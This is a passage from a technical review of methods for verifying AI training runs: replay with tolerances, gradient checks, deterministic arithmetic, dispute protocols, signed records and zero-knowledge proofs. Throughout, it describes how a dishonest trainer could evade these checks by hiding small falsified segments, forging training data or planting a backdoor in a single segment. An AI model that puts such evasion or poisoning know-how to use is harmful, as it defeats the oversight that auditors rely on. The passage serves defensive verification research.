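No tolerance could reliably separate an honest repetition of a whole run from an unrelated model. But the difference between an honest repetition and the original is hundreds of times smaller after one step than after a whole run. The difference was also well below the whole-run values in replays of about one epoch, or 390 steps, so the checkpoints that many developers already save may be frequent enough for this check.

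The distance between unrelated models is too loose a tolerance for short segments, because a trainer could pass by submitting unchanged weights. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few gradient updates, but an extra step of ordinary size could then go undetected.

SciCheck avoids the first problem much as Choi and colleagues do, by dividing the error by the distance travelled. If a segment starts at w, the trainer claims that it ends at w′, and the replay ends at ŵ, the error is

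‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖.

On this scale, a trainer who resubmits the starting weights has an error of 1. To set the tolerance, the checker trains a reference model, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by 10. The tolerance is never lower than 0.0001.

This check is weaker when the hardware is less repeatable. For SciCheck's image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between reference runs, because the graphics chip's convolution routines vary from one execution to the next. A tolerance of 0.84 accepts a claimed end point that differs from the replayed one by up to 84% of the segment's total movement. In one test, a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

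Precision and chip type also affect how closely a replay matches the original. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) replayed single training steps of four small models and measured the distance between the results. With 32-bit arithmetic on one chip, the distance was at most about 10⁻⁶. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, it reached 6 × 10⁻⁴. Minibatch size and model size had little effect.

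The team also trained a small image network on one type of chip and replayed it on another:

| Setting | Same chip type | Different chip type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The deterministic setting removed the difference on one type of chip but increased it between the two types. A checker who calibrated on only one type and set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest trainer who used the other. The checker has to calibrate on every type of chip the trainer may use, at the declared precision and segment length. A checker without access to those chips can't directly measure the right tolerance.

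### Comparing gradients instead of weights

The distance between two sets of weights counts changes in every direction equally, although some changes affect the model far more than others. OVIG therefore compares gradients. After replaying a segment, the checker computes the gradient on one minibatch at the replayed weights and again at the claimed weights. If the weights differ by a small vector v, the gradients differ by about Hv, where H is the Hessian, so the test tolerates larger weight differences in directions where the loss curves less. For example, a shift of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.01 in a direction with curvature 10 and by 0.0001 in a direction with curvature 0.1.

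OVIG also checks the differences in gradient entries against 46 limits rather than one. It sorts the differences by size and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, for both the absolute differences and the differences relative to the size of each entry. A segment passes only if all 46 values are within their limits. A single limit on the total length of the differences could miss a large deviation in one entry. For example, if honest rounding changes each of 1,000 entries by 10⁻⁶, the total length is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A limit that allows this would also accept a deviation of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in a single entry, which is 30 times as large as any honest difference.

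The limits, which Su and colleagues call the boundary, come from honest runs:

1. Train honestly for a few segments, for example five.
2. Replay each segment on every type of chip in the calibration set.
3. For each gradient entry, keep the largest difference over all segments and chips.
4. Take the 23 percentiles of these largest differences.
5. Multiply them by a safety factor, which is 3 in most of the tests.

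The calibration set had ten types of graphics chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The team fine-tuned four models: the language model Qwen3-4B on instructions, BERT-large on news classification, the image classifier ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on captioned photographs. Differences between honest runs were usually largest early in training, so limits set from the first steps tended to be loose enough for the rest.

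Without the safety factor, limits from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the safety factor, the team applied limits from one configuration to another. These rejected at most 1.1% of honest steps, which happened when limits from mathematics problems were applied to a run on general instructions. Limits from general instructions rejected no honest steps in a run on mathematics problems.

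The tests also covered four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each minibatch, reusing an old gradient, computing in lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every affected segment. Typical differences were about 700 to 2.4 million times the limits, and the smallest margin came from changing one input token for Qwen3-4B.

A harder test assumed that the trainer knew the limits. The trainer pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check would allow. Su and colleagues compared OVIG with a limit on weight distance, set at the largest honest distance they had measured. The table gives the share of targeted answers that changed without the check rejecting the run:

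| Model | Check | 1-step segments | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Weight distance | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large | Weight distance | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 | Weight distance | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | OVIG | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer segments need a looser weight tolerance, and by 2,000 steps the tolerance was too loose to protect two of the models. Even then, the push that OVIG's limits allowed was too small to change an answer. This is strong evidence that the limits prevent the kind of manipulation tested, but another kind might better exploit directions in which the gradient barely changes.

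Su and colleagues restrict their claim to deviations that show up in the gradients. They exclude attacks on the optimizer state. This exclusion matters for AdamW because the replay starts from the optimizer state that the trainer committed, and the final gradient comparison depends only on the weights. OVIG includes a separate consistency check for the optimizer state, but the team didn't test it against deliberate manipulation. The checker can save time by comparing only 200,000 of 24.9 million gradient entries, but this sample would usually miss a change confined to a few entries.

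Verification adds a reported 14.3% to the resources needed for training, excluding calibration. This figure is for a modelled run of one million steps that fine-tunes 24.9 million parameters of Qwen3-4B with plain SGD. Five checkers each replay 5% of the run in segments of 2,000 steps. With one-step segments, training and verification together would take 16.5 times the resources of training alone, mostly because of the extra loading and hashing. The 2,000-step segments also reduce the trainer's storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

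### Screening a run by its statistics

Replay needs checkpoints, which are large. A check that used only the numbers the trainer logs at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient, would need less storage. SciCheck combines both approaches. The checker trains a reference model on part of the same data and uses its log to train a "judge", a neural network that flags unusual sequences of these numbers. The checker screens the submitted log with the judge, then replays ten segments of 50 steps.

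One of the statistics, the effective signal, is the square of the mean of the gradient's entries divided by the mean of their squares. Flipping the signs of a random share s of the entries leaves the mean of the squares unchanged but multiplies the mean by 1 − 2s, so the effective signal is multiplied by (1 − 2s)². It falls to 64% of its original value with 10% of the signs flipped, and to 16% with 30% flipped. SciCheck rejects a run below 40% of the reference model's value, so it catches the 30% case but usually misses the 10% case.

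Nguyen and colleagues tested the framework on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The dishonest trainers flipped gradient signs, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped part of the run and made up the rest of the record. The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that the check rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. The score is 1 for a perfect check and would be 0.40 here for a check that rejected every run.

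| Network | F1, full check | F1, statistics only | Honest runs rejected by the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier for physics data | 0.966 | 0.558 | 0% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 0.433 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs its input) | 0.976 | 0.609 | 0% |

The team chose the thresholds for the statistics-only scores separately for each network. Replay alone matched the full check on two networks and did slightly better on the image classifier, with an F1 of 0.922, because the statistics added only false rejections there.

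Statistics alone did not expose fabricated records. When a dishonest trainer filled the gaps with numbers based on genuine training, detectors ranked a fabricated record as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The trainer supplies the log, so a detector that uses only the log can't establish whether the logged computation took place.

The full check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one training run. Most of that time goes to training the reference model, while replaying the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. For a large language model, a full-length reference run would defeat the purpose of checking only a sample.

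### How many segments to replay

Suppose a share s of the segments is false and replay exposes every false segment that the checker draws. Each random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − s. All k draws miss with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

(The number of draws k is unrelated to K, the number of local steps.) The formula treats the draws as independent. If the checker never draws the same segment twice, the chance is slightly higher. Solving for k gives the number of segments needed for a chosen detection probability p:

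k ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − s).

| Share of segments that is false | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When a small share s of the run is false, detecting it with 95% probability takes about 3/s draws, however long the run is. In SciCheck's tests with a tenth of the run false, ten draws should have let at most 35% of fabricated records pass, and the measured rates were 31–49% depending on the network. The highest rate was largely due to unlucky draws, and only one of its passes was due to the loose tolerance described earlier.

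The formula gives little protection against a small falsification. In a run of 10,000 segments, 299 random draws include a false segment with these probabilities:

| False segments | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is the share of the run that the checker replays, so 95% detection would require replaying 9,500 of 10,000 segments. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance for their own runs as 1.5–12%, and mention that a trainer might use one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs, ten draws of 100-step segments would include the step with the altered row only about 10% of the time, and even then the change might fall within the tolerance.

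A tolerance lowers the detection probability whatever share s of the segments is false. If replay exposes a false segment with probability d instead of always, each draw finds one with probability sd, and the probability of detection in k draws becomes 1 − (1 − sd)^k. With d = 0.5 and s = 1%, 95% detection takes 598 draws instead of 299. To estimate d, the checker has to deliberately make the kinds of changes that matter and count how often replay detects them.

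False rejections add up in the same way. If each honest segment fails with probability f, an honest run fails with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k over k draws. At OVIG's worst transfer rate of 1.1%, 25 draws would reject 24% of honest runs. Even at 0.1%, 299 draws would reject 26%. To reject fewer than 1% of honest runs with 299 draws, at most about one honest segment in 30,000 can fail.

Confirming such a low false-rejection rate takes a lot of calibration data. OVIG's shortcut tests had no false rejections among 800 honest segments per setting, but a true rate of 0.37% would produce that result about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.0037)^800 is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below one in 30,000 with the same confidence would take about 90,000 honest segments with no false rejections. A checker with less data could replay a failed segment on the trainer's type of chip before rejecting the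 run.

With shorter segments, a verifier can replay less of the run for the same chance of catching a false segment. Suppose a run of a million steps is divided into 500 segments of 2,000 steps, and five are false. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one false segment, the verifier has to replay 225 randomly chosen segments, or 45% of the run. If the same run is divided into 10,000 segments of 100 steps, and 100 are false, the verifier needs 299 segments, or 3% of the run. Shorter segments also allow a tighter tolerance, but the trainer has to store 20 times as many checkpoints.

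OVIG uses a deposit to deter cheating that its checks would probably miss. In its main setting, the checkers replay 25 of 500 segments, so they have a 5% chance of catching a single false segment. The trainer pays the deposit in advance and loses it if any replayed segment fails. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 makes cheating unprofitable in this setting, rising to about $2,436 if the checkers replay only 1% of the run. These figures depend on an estimate of what the trainer would gain by cheating. For a state, or a trainer who wants to hide a dangerous capability, that gain may far exceed any practical deposit.

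### Whether an update identifies its data

Even a perfect match doesn't always show which data the trainer used. For instance, a model with one weight w and the loss ½(w − x)² has the gradient w − x on an example x. A minibatch with x = 1 and x = 3 then has the average gradient w − 2, and so does a minibatch with x = 0 and x = 4. If the trainer used one of these minibatches and reported the other, the replay would match even with a tolerance of zero.

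Thudi and colleagues turned this into a general objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Machine unlearning removes an example's influence from a trained model, such as when a person asks a company to delete their data. They prove that minibatch SGD allows "forging", in which different data can account for the same training record. A company could then claim, without retraining its model, that the model had never used someone's data.

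According to Suliman and colleagues, the proof covers any tolerance above zero but relies on very large minibatches. If two datasets come from the same source, the chance that a minibatch from one has a near match in the other approaches 1 as the minibatches grow. This is because averages over more examples vary less, so almost any two minibatches that are large enough give nearly the same update.

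In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues replied with a test for particular checkpoints. They give conditions under which no other set of examples can produce the weights recorded at that step. The conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint they sampled. In a talk of the same name, Baluta proposed that courts use the test to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

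This answers the question for exact matches but not for near matches. Baluta and colleagues argue that the checker should accept no error, because the same seeds, software and hardware should repeat the computation exactly. Suliman and colleagues object that the original hardware is often unavailable and that the analysis covers only the forging methods known at the time.

Suliman and colleagues then measured whether those methods could hide within honest rounding. The methods search the rest of the dataset for examples that give a similar update. The table compares the resulting error in one step with the largest honest error:

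| Examples replaced | Arithmetic | Forged error, as a multiple of the honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minibatch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | At least 10,000 |
| Whole minibatch | bfloat16 | About 100 |
| One example | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | From 10 to nearly 100,000 |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | From 1 to 10 |

A checker with a well-calibrated tolerance would easily detect a replaced minibatch. The last row is more worrying, because large language models often train in bfloat16 with hundreds of sequences per minibatch. The tolerance is also larger for a segment of many steps than for the single steps in this test.

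Forging was easiest for examples on which the model already had a low loss, because their gradients are small and removing them hardly changes the update. If the change from omitting an example falls within the tolerance, that example had little effect on that step. This may reassure a checker who wants to know what the model can do, but not a court that has to decide whether the trainer used a protected text.

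Later attacks may also be stronger than those tested so far. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that finding an exact forgery made of valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) develops bounds on forging for minibatch SGD, partly to analyse attacks that depend less on numerical precision.

A checker can make forging harder by limiting the trainer's choice of data. In OVIG, the published dataset and seeds determine every minibatch before training starts, so the trainer can't search for more convenient ones afterwards. Choi and colleagues propose a way for trainers to commit to a random seed in advance, for the same purpose. Neither measure helps if the trainer prepared a false dataset before publishing it.

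### Testing the claimed data directly

A checker can complement replay by looking for traces of the claimed data in the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues call any protocol that convinces a checker which data produced a model a "proof of training data". One of their tests works because models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. If the trainer used an example in a segment, the loss on that example should be unusually low at the next checkpoint. The test requires only the loss, not gradients or repeated training steps, so a checker can test many more segments this way than by replaying them.

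Timing matters because such traces can fade, as they did in Speck and Shepard's experiment. A checker with regular checkpoints might find traces that could be missed in the final weights alone.

The test is better at exposing false claims about included data than at finding undeclared data, because the checker can measure the loss on every example in the record but doesn't know which other examples to try. The test is also a poor defence against small manipulations. When Su and colleagues adapted it to ten-step segments, 86% of targeted changes to Qwen3-4B still succeeded, the same share as with no check. They tested the memorization score without the rest of Choi and colleagues' protocol, which also replays selected segments.

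## Replay exactly, or prove the computation

A checker doesn't need a tolerance if every honest execution of the declared run gives identical bits. A trainer then can't hide an extra step or a replaced example among rounding differences. Methods for reaching this standard differ mainly in how much they slow down training and whom the checker has to trust.

### Make the arithmetic repeatable

Two runs on the same chips can differ because a graphics chip splits a long sum among many processors, and each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a fix for the backward pass of attention, the operation in which tokens exchange information. Each processor writes its part to a separate buffer, and the buffers are then added in a fixed order. Mixture-of-experts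 layers needed a similar fix because several chips wrote to the same buffer at once.

DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant. A kernel is the code that runs one operation on the chip, and it is batch-invariant if each token's output is bit-for-bit identical wherever the token sits in the batch. To do this, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication and mostly stopped splitting single sums among processors. It describes the overhead as minimal.

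Other reports give larger slowdowns, partly because they cover different operations. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, but reports that deterministic attention can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its improved schedule makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that using a fixed order lowers matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20%. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the basic version of Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels lowered text-generation throughput by about 61.5%. Thinking Machines later used the approach for fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

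Attention is only part of a training step, so the whole step can slow down less than attention does. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured complete steps of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips. Deterministic settings added 1.6% to the step time with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Attention caused most of the slowdown.

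### When the number of chips changes

Repeatable results on one cluster don't guarantee the same results on a larger one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests of a 7-billion-parameter model in which changes in batch size, number of chips and chip generation together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

Batch invariance solves part of this problem, because each token's output stays the same whichever worker processes it. But a weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from all tokens, and the number of workers affects how the program groups them. With eight contributions, two workers compute (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h), while four workers compute (a + b) + (c + d) + (e + f) + (g + h). Rounding can make the two totals differ.

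A fixed tree of additions removes the difference. Suppose every run first computes a + b, c + d, e + f and g + h, then combines neighbouring results until one total remains. One, two, four or eight chips can do this work without changing any of the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) applies this method to matrices split across chips, in text generation and reinforcement learning. The same method could in principle also sum gradients over M workers in pretraining.

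Without such a tree, the declared run has to fix the number of workers and the order in which the program adds their gradients. A checker with fewer chips of the same type can then process the shards one after another and add the gradients in that order. For DeepSeek's training, the checker would also need a record of the random numbers the program uses to round the gradients of expert layers up or down before workers exchange them.

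Fixing the order of communication can slow it down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found almost no overhead for the exchanges needed when chips divide the stored weights among themselves. But when chips split individual matrices, the deterministic settings of NVIDIA's communication library reduced bandwidth within a machine by 64% or 89%. The team proposes a custom program to avoid this loss.

### Different hardware: RepOps

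A checker may not have the trainer's type of chip. *RepDL*, an open-source library from Microsoft, addresses this by enforcing correct rounding and making results independent of execution order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models with a library called RepOps. Most of the team work at Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power.

RepOps lets a chip compute the entries of a matrix product in any order but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. Chips with different numbers of processors can therefore divide the entries differently and still produce the same bits, as long as they follow the same rounding standard.

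Gensyn's own benchmarks compare RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, both in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Train DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 258% |
| Train DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Train Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 374% |
| Train Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tune Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The developers of RepOps report inconsistent overheads for matrix multiplication. Their introduction gives less than 30% for large matrices, but their results section gives about 35% on one chip and 60–70% on another. The library doesn't yet support 16-bit arithmetic, so a trainer who normally uses it would also incur the overhead of switching to 32 bits. RepOps also covers only one chip per run, and the developers leave training on several chips to future work.

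### Settling a dispute: Verde

With identical bits, two parties who disagree about a long run can find the exact operation where their results first differ. Verde does this with two or more trainers and a referee, who has much less computing power:

1. Each trainer carries out the declared run and publishes a hash of the result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both trainers send hashes of N evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first mismatch.
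3. The trainers rerun the interval just before that mismatch and send N more hashes. They repeat this until the interval is a single step.
4. For that step, the trainers send a hash for every operation, covering its inputs, its type and its outputs. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
5. If the trainers disagree about the type or inputs, the referee compares their claims with the declared model and the committed hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee computes that one operation.

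For a run of 64,000 steps with N = 20, the intervals shrink from 3,200 steps to 160, then 8, then 1. Each trainer repeats about 5% of the steps. With N = 100, this falls to about 1%, but the trainers must store more checkpoints. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Arun and colleagues estimate that the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes with N = 20 and a few terabytes with N = 100. These figures count only the weights, and including Adam's optimizer state would roughly triple them.

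Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers report the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The guarantee also requires a second complete training run, which at least doubles the compute before adding the overhead of RepOps.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how Verde is used in Judge, a product that evaluates models rather than training them. For training, the company suggests a version that needs less computation, in which a second party replays one randomly chosen interval and a penalty deters cheating. This version no longer guarantees that every false step is caught.

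### Share the ambiguous roundings

A trainer can also keep using ordinary chip code and record the few places where another chip might round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, introduced this method. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips usually affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding removes.

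The exception is a value close to a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The trainer's chip gives 0.12499999, which becomes 0.12, while the auditor's chip gives 0.12500001, which becomes 0.13. The trainer therefore records in a log that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 0.12.

The trainer logs "up" or "down" only for values near a rounding boundary and "ignore" for the rest. Recording a direction for every value would cause errors. If the trainer has 0.12000001 and the auditor has 0.11999999, both round to 0.12 without a logged direction, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 0.11. Because each entry has three possible values, five entries fit into one byte.

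The method gave identical weights across every pairing of three NVIDIA chips (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), both when training ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and when fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Compressed log per step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | About 25 | About 21 |

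Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is a bigger problem. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its complete log would take more than 7 terabytes, even though the auditor uses only a tiny fraction of the entries. Coarser rounding removed the need for corrections in these two tasks but slowed training.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. With n ambiguous roundings, a trainer could choose among up to 2ⁿ models that all pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every candidate is still trained with the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. An auditor should also test that each corrected value lies near a rounding boundary, since the correction rule in the paper's main text checks only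 the direction of rounding.

As in Verde, a search through hashed checkpoints finds the first disagreement, which a judge can then examine. The client needs at least one honest auditor who can repeat the whole run, and the trainer must trust that auditor with its weights and data. The method hasn't yet been extended to distributed training.

### A signed record with occasional replay

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs on the trainer's own machines, monitors every training step, replays a random 1% of the steps and writes a signed record for others to check. A second party therefore doesn't need to repeat the training. Each replay uses the same hardware as the original step, which avoids differences between chip types.

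For each step, the record contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The software commits to these values before deciding whether to replay the step. Each entry's signature also covers the previous entry, so a trainer can't remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain.

To make a weight fingerprint, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result. This is faster than saving all the weights, but it misses some changes. Suppose a layer has two weights and the fingerprint records only their sum. A trainer can then hide a change to one weight only by making an equal and opposite change to the other. In a large matrix, a change that preserves the fingerprint generally has to affect many weights, so it is easier to catch by checking a few of them individually.

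An outside checker verifies the signatures, confirms that each step starts where the previous one ended, and compares the final model with the record. This takes one processor core and no training. The record also contains hashes of every short passage of training text, so the checker can look up whether a particular passage appears. The checker would miss a reworded passage because its hashes would be different.

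Liu and Sharma tested models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They trained a 1.03-billion-parameter model on two chips with gradient averaging, and a 2.02-billion-parameter model with its matrices divided between two chips. With 1% of steps replayed, training the larger model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The system caught nearly all attacks that altered enough data to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread these attacks evenly over the run. If a trainer put all the altered data into one step, the system would have only a 1% chance of replaying that step.

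The record depends on the program that signs it, which runs on the untrusted trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to protect its secret keys. They assume the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. Anyone who broke this protection could sign a false record that looks genuine. The formal proof avoids this weakness by assuming a cryptographically secure form of attestation, but the reported speed comes from the version with disguised code.

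### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. A trainer could use one to prove that a model came from the declared procedure while keeping its weights, data and architecture secret. The checker would not need an honest second trainer or a protected program on the trainer's machine.

Working proof systems are far from the scale of a large training run. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, ZKML takes about an hour to prove that an 81-million-parameter model produced a given output, and zkLLM takes less than 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Neither covers training, which adds a backward pass and a weight update. VeriLoRA covers both, taking about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

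Researchers have proved complete training steps only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved one step of a 10-million-parameter image network. Srivastava and colleagues report that this took 22 minutes for 16 images, while Arun and colleagues report about 15 minutes. The rounding-log method took 6 seconds for a comparable step. Liu and Sharma report that another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per update at 10 million parameters.

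These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one a chip normally performs. Their mathematics requires exact integer arithmetic, so developers first convert the model to numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point. The proof therefore does not cover the original floating-point rounding.

The June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove the chip's actual floating-point operations. In their design:

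1. The trainer publishes hashes of the architecture, dataset and initial weights before training.
2. At every step, the trainer's chips hash six tensors per layer, and devices controlled by the auditor hash the traffic between machines. The second record makes it harder to invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
3. Once the trainer can no longer change the hashes, the auditor chooses a step and some random entries in its tensors.
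4. The trainer reloads the weights, repeats the chosen computation and passes the values to a proof program.
5. The program proves that these values match the hashes and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs under the chip's rounding rules.

Checking only a sample of entries makes the proof practical but can miss small errors. If 4,605 entries are checked per matrix product, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the product's entries is about 10⁻²⁰. But in the team's example of a 405-billion-parameter model, one matrix product has about 33.6 million entries, and the check would miss an error in just one of them about 99.99% of the time.

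Most of the proposal's headline figures are projections:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training costs 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing costs 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimized program that doesn't exist yet |
| Total trainer overhead is about 2–10% at 405 billion parameters | Projected from the two rows above |
| A proof of one full step takes about 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |
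| A deployable prototype is possible in about 36 months | Projected, and dependent on solving open problems |

The 7-hour figure assumes that a full step requires 2.6 × 10¹³ elementary checks and that the cluster can prove a billion per second. The number of checks per multiplication is also an estimate, and the time could fall by nearly half or rise by two-thirds across the team's stated range.

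The largest uncertainty is whether the backward pass can be proved at a useful scale. The team knows of no zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Its first target is a model with only a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle at that scale would require a different protocol. The current design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.

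### Choosing a method

Exact checks can reject an honest trainer because of a hardware error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours. When the trainer repeats an affected step on working hardware, the result doesn't match the committed checkpoint. Deliberate tampering would cause the same mismatch, and the team lists distinguishing hardware errors from tampering as an open problem.

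All four approaches confirm only that the trainer followed the declared procedure, within the limits of each check. They don't show that this procedure is equivalent to sequential training. For example, an exact replay of an eight-worker DiLoCo run would reproduce its weights, including every difference from sequential training caused by model averaging.

| Method | Trust assumption | Trainer overhead | Checker cost | Largest demonstrated model |
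|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps and Verde | At least one trainer is honest, and all chips follow the same rounding standard | 67–374% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model, by Gensyn's benchmarks | A second full run by another trainer, and one operation by the referee | 1 billion parameters for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
| Rounding logs | At least one auditor is honest, and chips differ by less than a set threshold | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus 18–96 MB per step | A full run at 1.3–1.7 times the usual time | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning |
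| Training Witnesses | The trainer can't forge, extract or alter the signing program | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory at 2 billion parameters | Reading the record on one processor core | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography is secure, and in the 2026 proposal the auditor's network record is reliable | Projected at 2–10% for the 2026 proposal | A short proof to verify, while generating proofs would cost a projected 0.33% of the training budget | Tens of millions of parameters for full training steps, 13 billion for one fine-tuning step |

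## Audit a run spread over many workers

A model-averaging run is already split into each worker's local training and the averaging that ends each round, and a checker can test these separately. The checker replays only a sample of the local training, because repeating it takes a lot of compute, but can recompute all of the averaging, which takes little.

### A worked audit

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a trainer declares a DiLoCo run with M = 16 workers, K = 30 local steps per round and R = 1,000 rounds. The model has 10 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens, so each worker processes about 12.5 million tokens per round. If one worker's round counts as one segment, the run has 16,000 segments.

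The audit has six steps:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and the rule that assigns examples to workers.
2. The checker confirms that the assignment follows the declared rule.
3. After each round, the trainer commits to every worker's final weights and optimizer state.
4. The checker draws 299 segments at random and replays them.
5. For every round, the checker recomputes the average and the outer step.
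6. The checker follows the hashes from the starting weights to the delivered model.

How the data is assigned to workers matters because sorting it by kind, instead of mixing it, can change what a run converges to. The 200 billion tokens make about 195 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. A 32-byte hash for each sequence and its position in the dataset takes up about 6 GB in total, so the checker can compare the workers' complete lists to confirm that they don't overlap and that together they cover the dataset. This confirms which data the trainer assigned to each worker, and the replays test whether the workers used it.

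Each replay starts from the round's shared weights and the worker's own optimizer state. The checker compares the final weights and optimizer state with the committed ones, exactly if the arithmetic allows it and otherwise within a tolerance. If the checker compared only the weights, a worker could alter its AdamW state between rounds and steer its later steps.

Replaying 299 of 16,000 segments takes about 1.9% of the training compute. A checker with hardware equal to one worker's needs as much time as 299 rounds, or 30% of the length of the run, because the original workers trained in parallel. A checker with more hardware can run many replays at once, since each starts from its own checkpoint.

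Recomputing all 1,000 averages and outer steps takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, compared with about 1.2 × 10²² for the training. Most of the time goes into reading 640 TB of final weights, which takes about 18 hours at 10 GB per second. Checking every average is worth the time because one false average can replace the whole model, and a checker who recomputed only 19 of the 1,000 rounds would miss it 98% of the time.

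The checker can require the averages to match exactly if the declared run fixes the order in which the program adds the 16 values and the points at which it rounds. Any chip that follows the same rounding standard then gives the same bits. The checker has to average the weights that the workers committed to, because replayed weights may differ from them by rounding.

The hash of each round's result must match the hash of the next round's shared starting weights, and each worker must start a round with the optimizer state it had at the end of the previous one. The outer momentum buffer starts at zero, so the checker can carry it forward from round to round. The outer step of round 1,000 must produce the delivered model.

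### Storing the record

With 32-bit numbers and two optimizer values per weight, one round of the example run needs the following storage:

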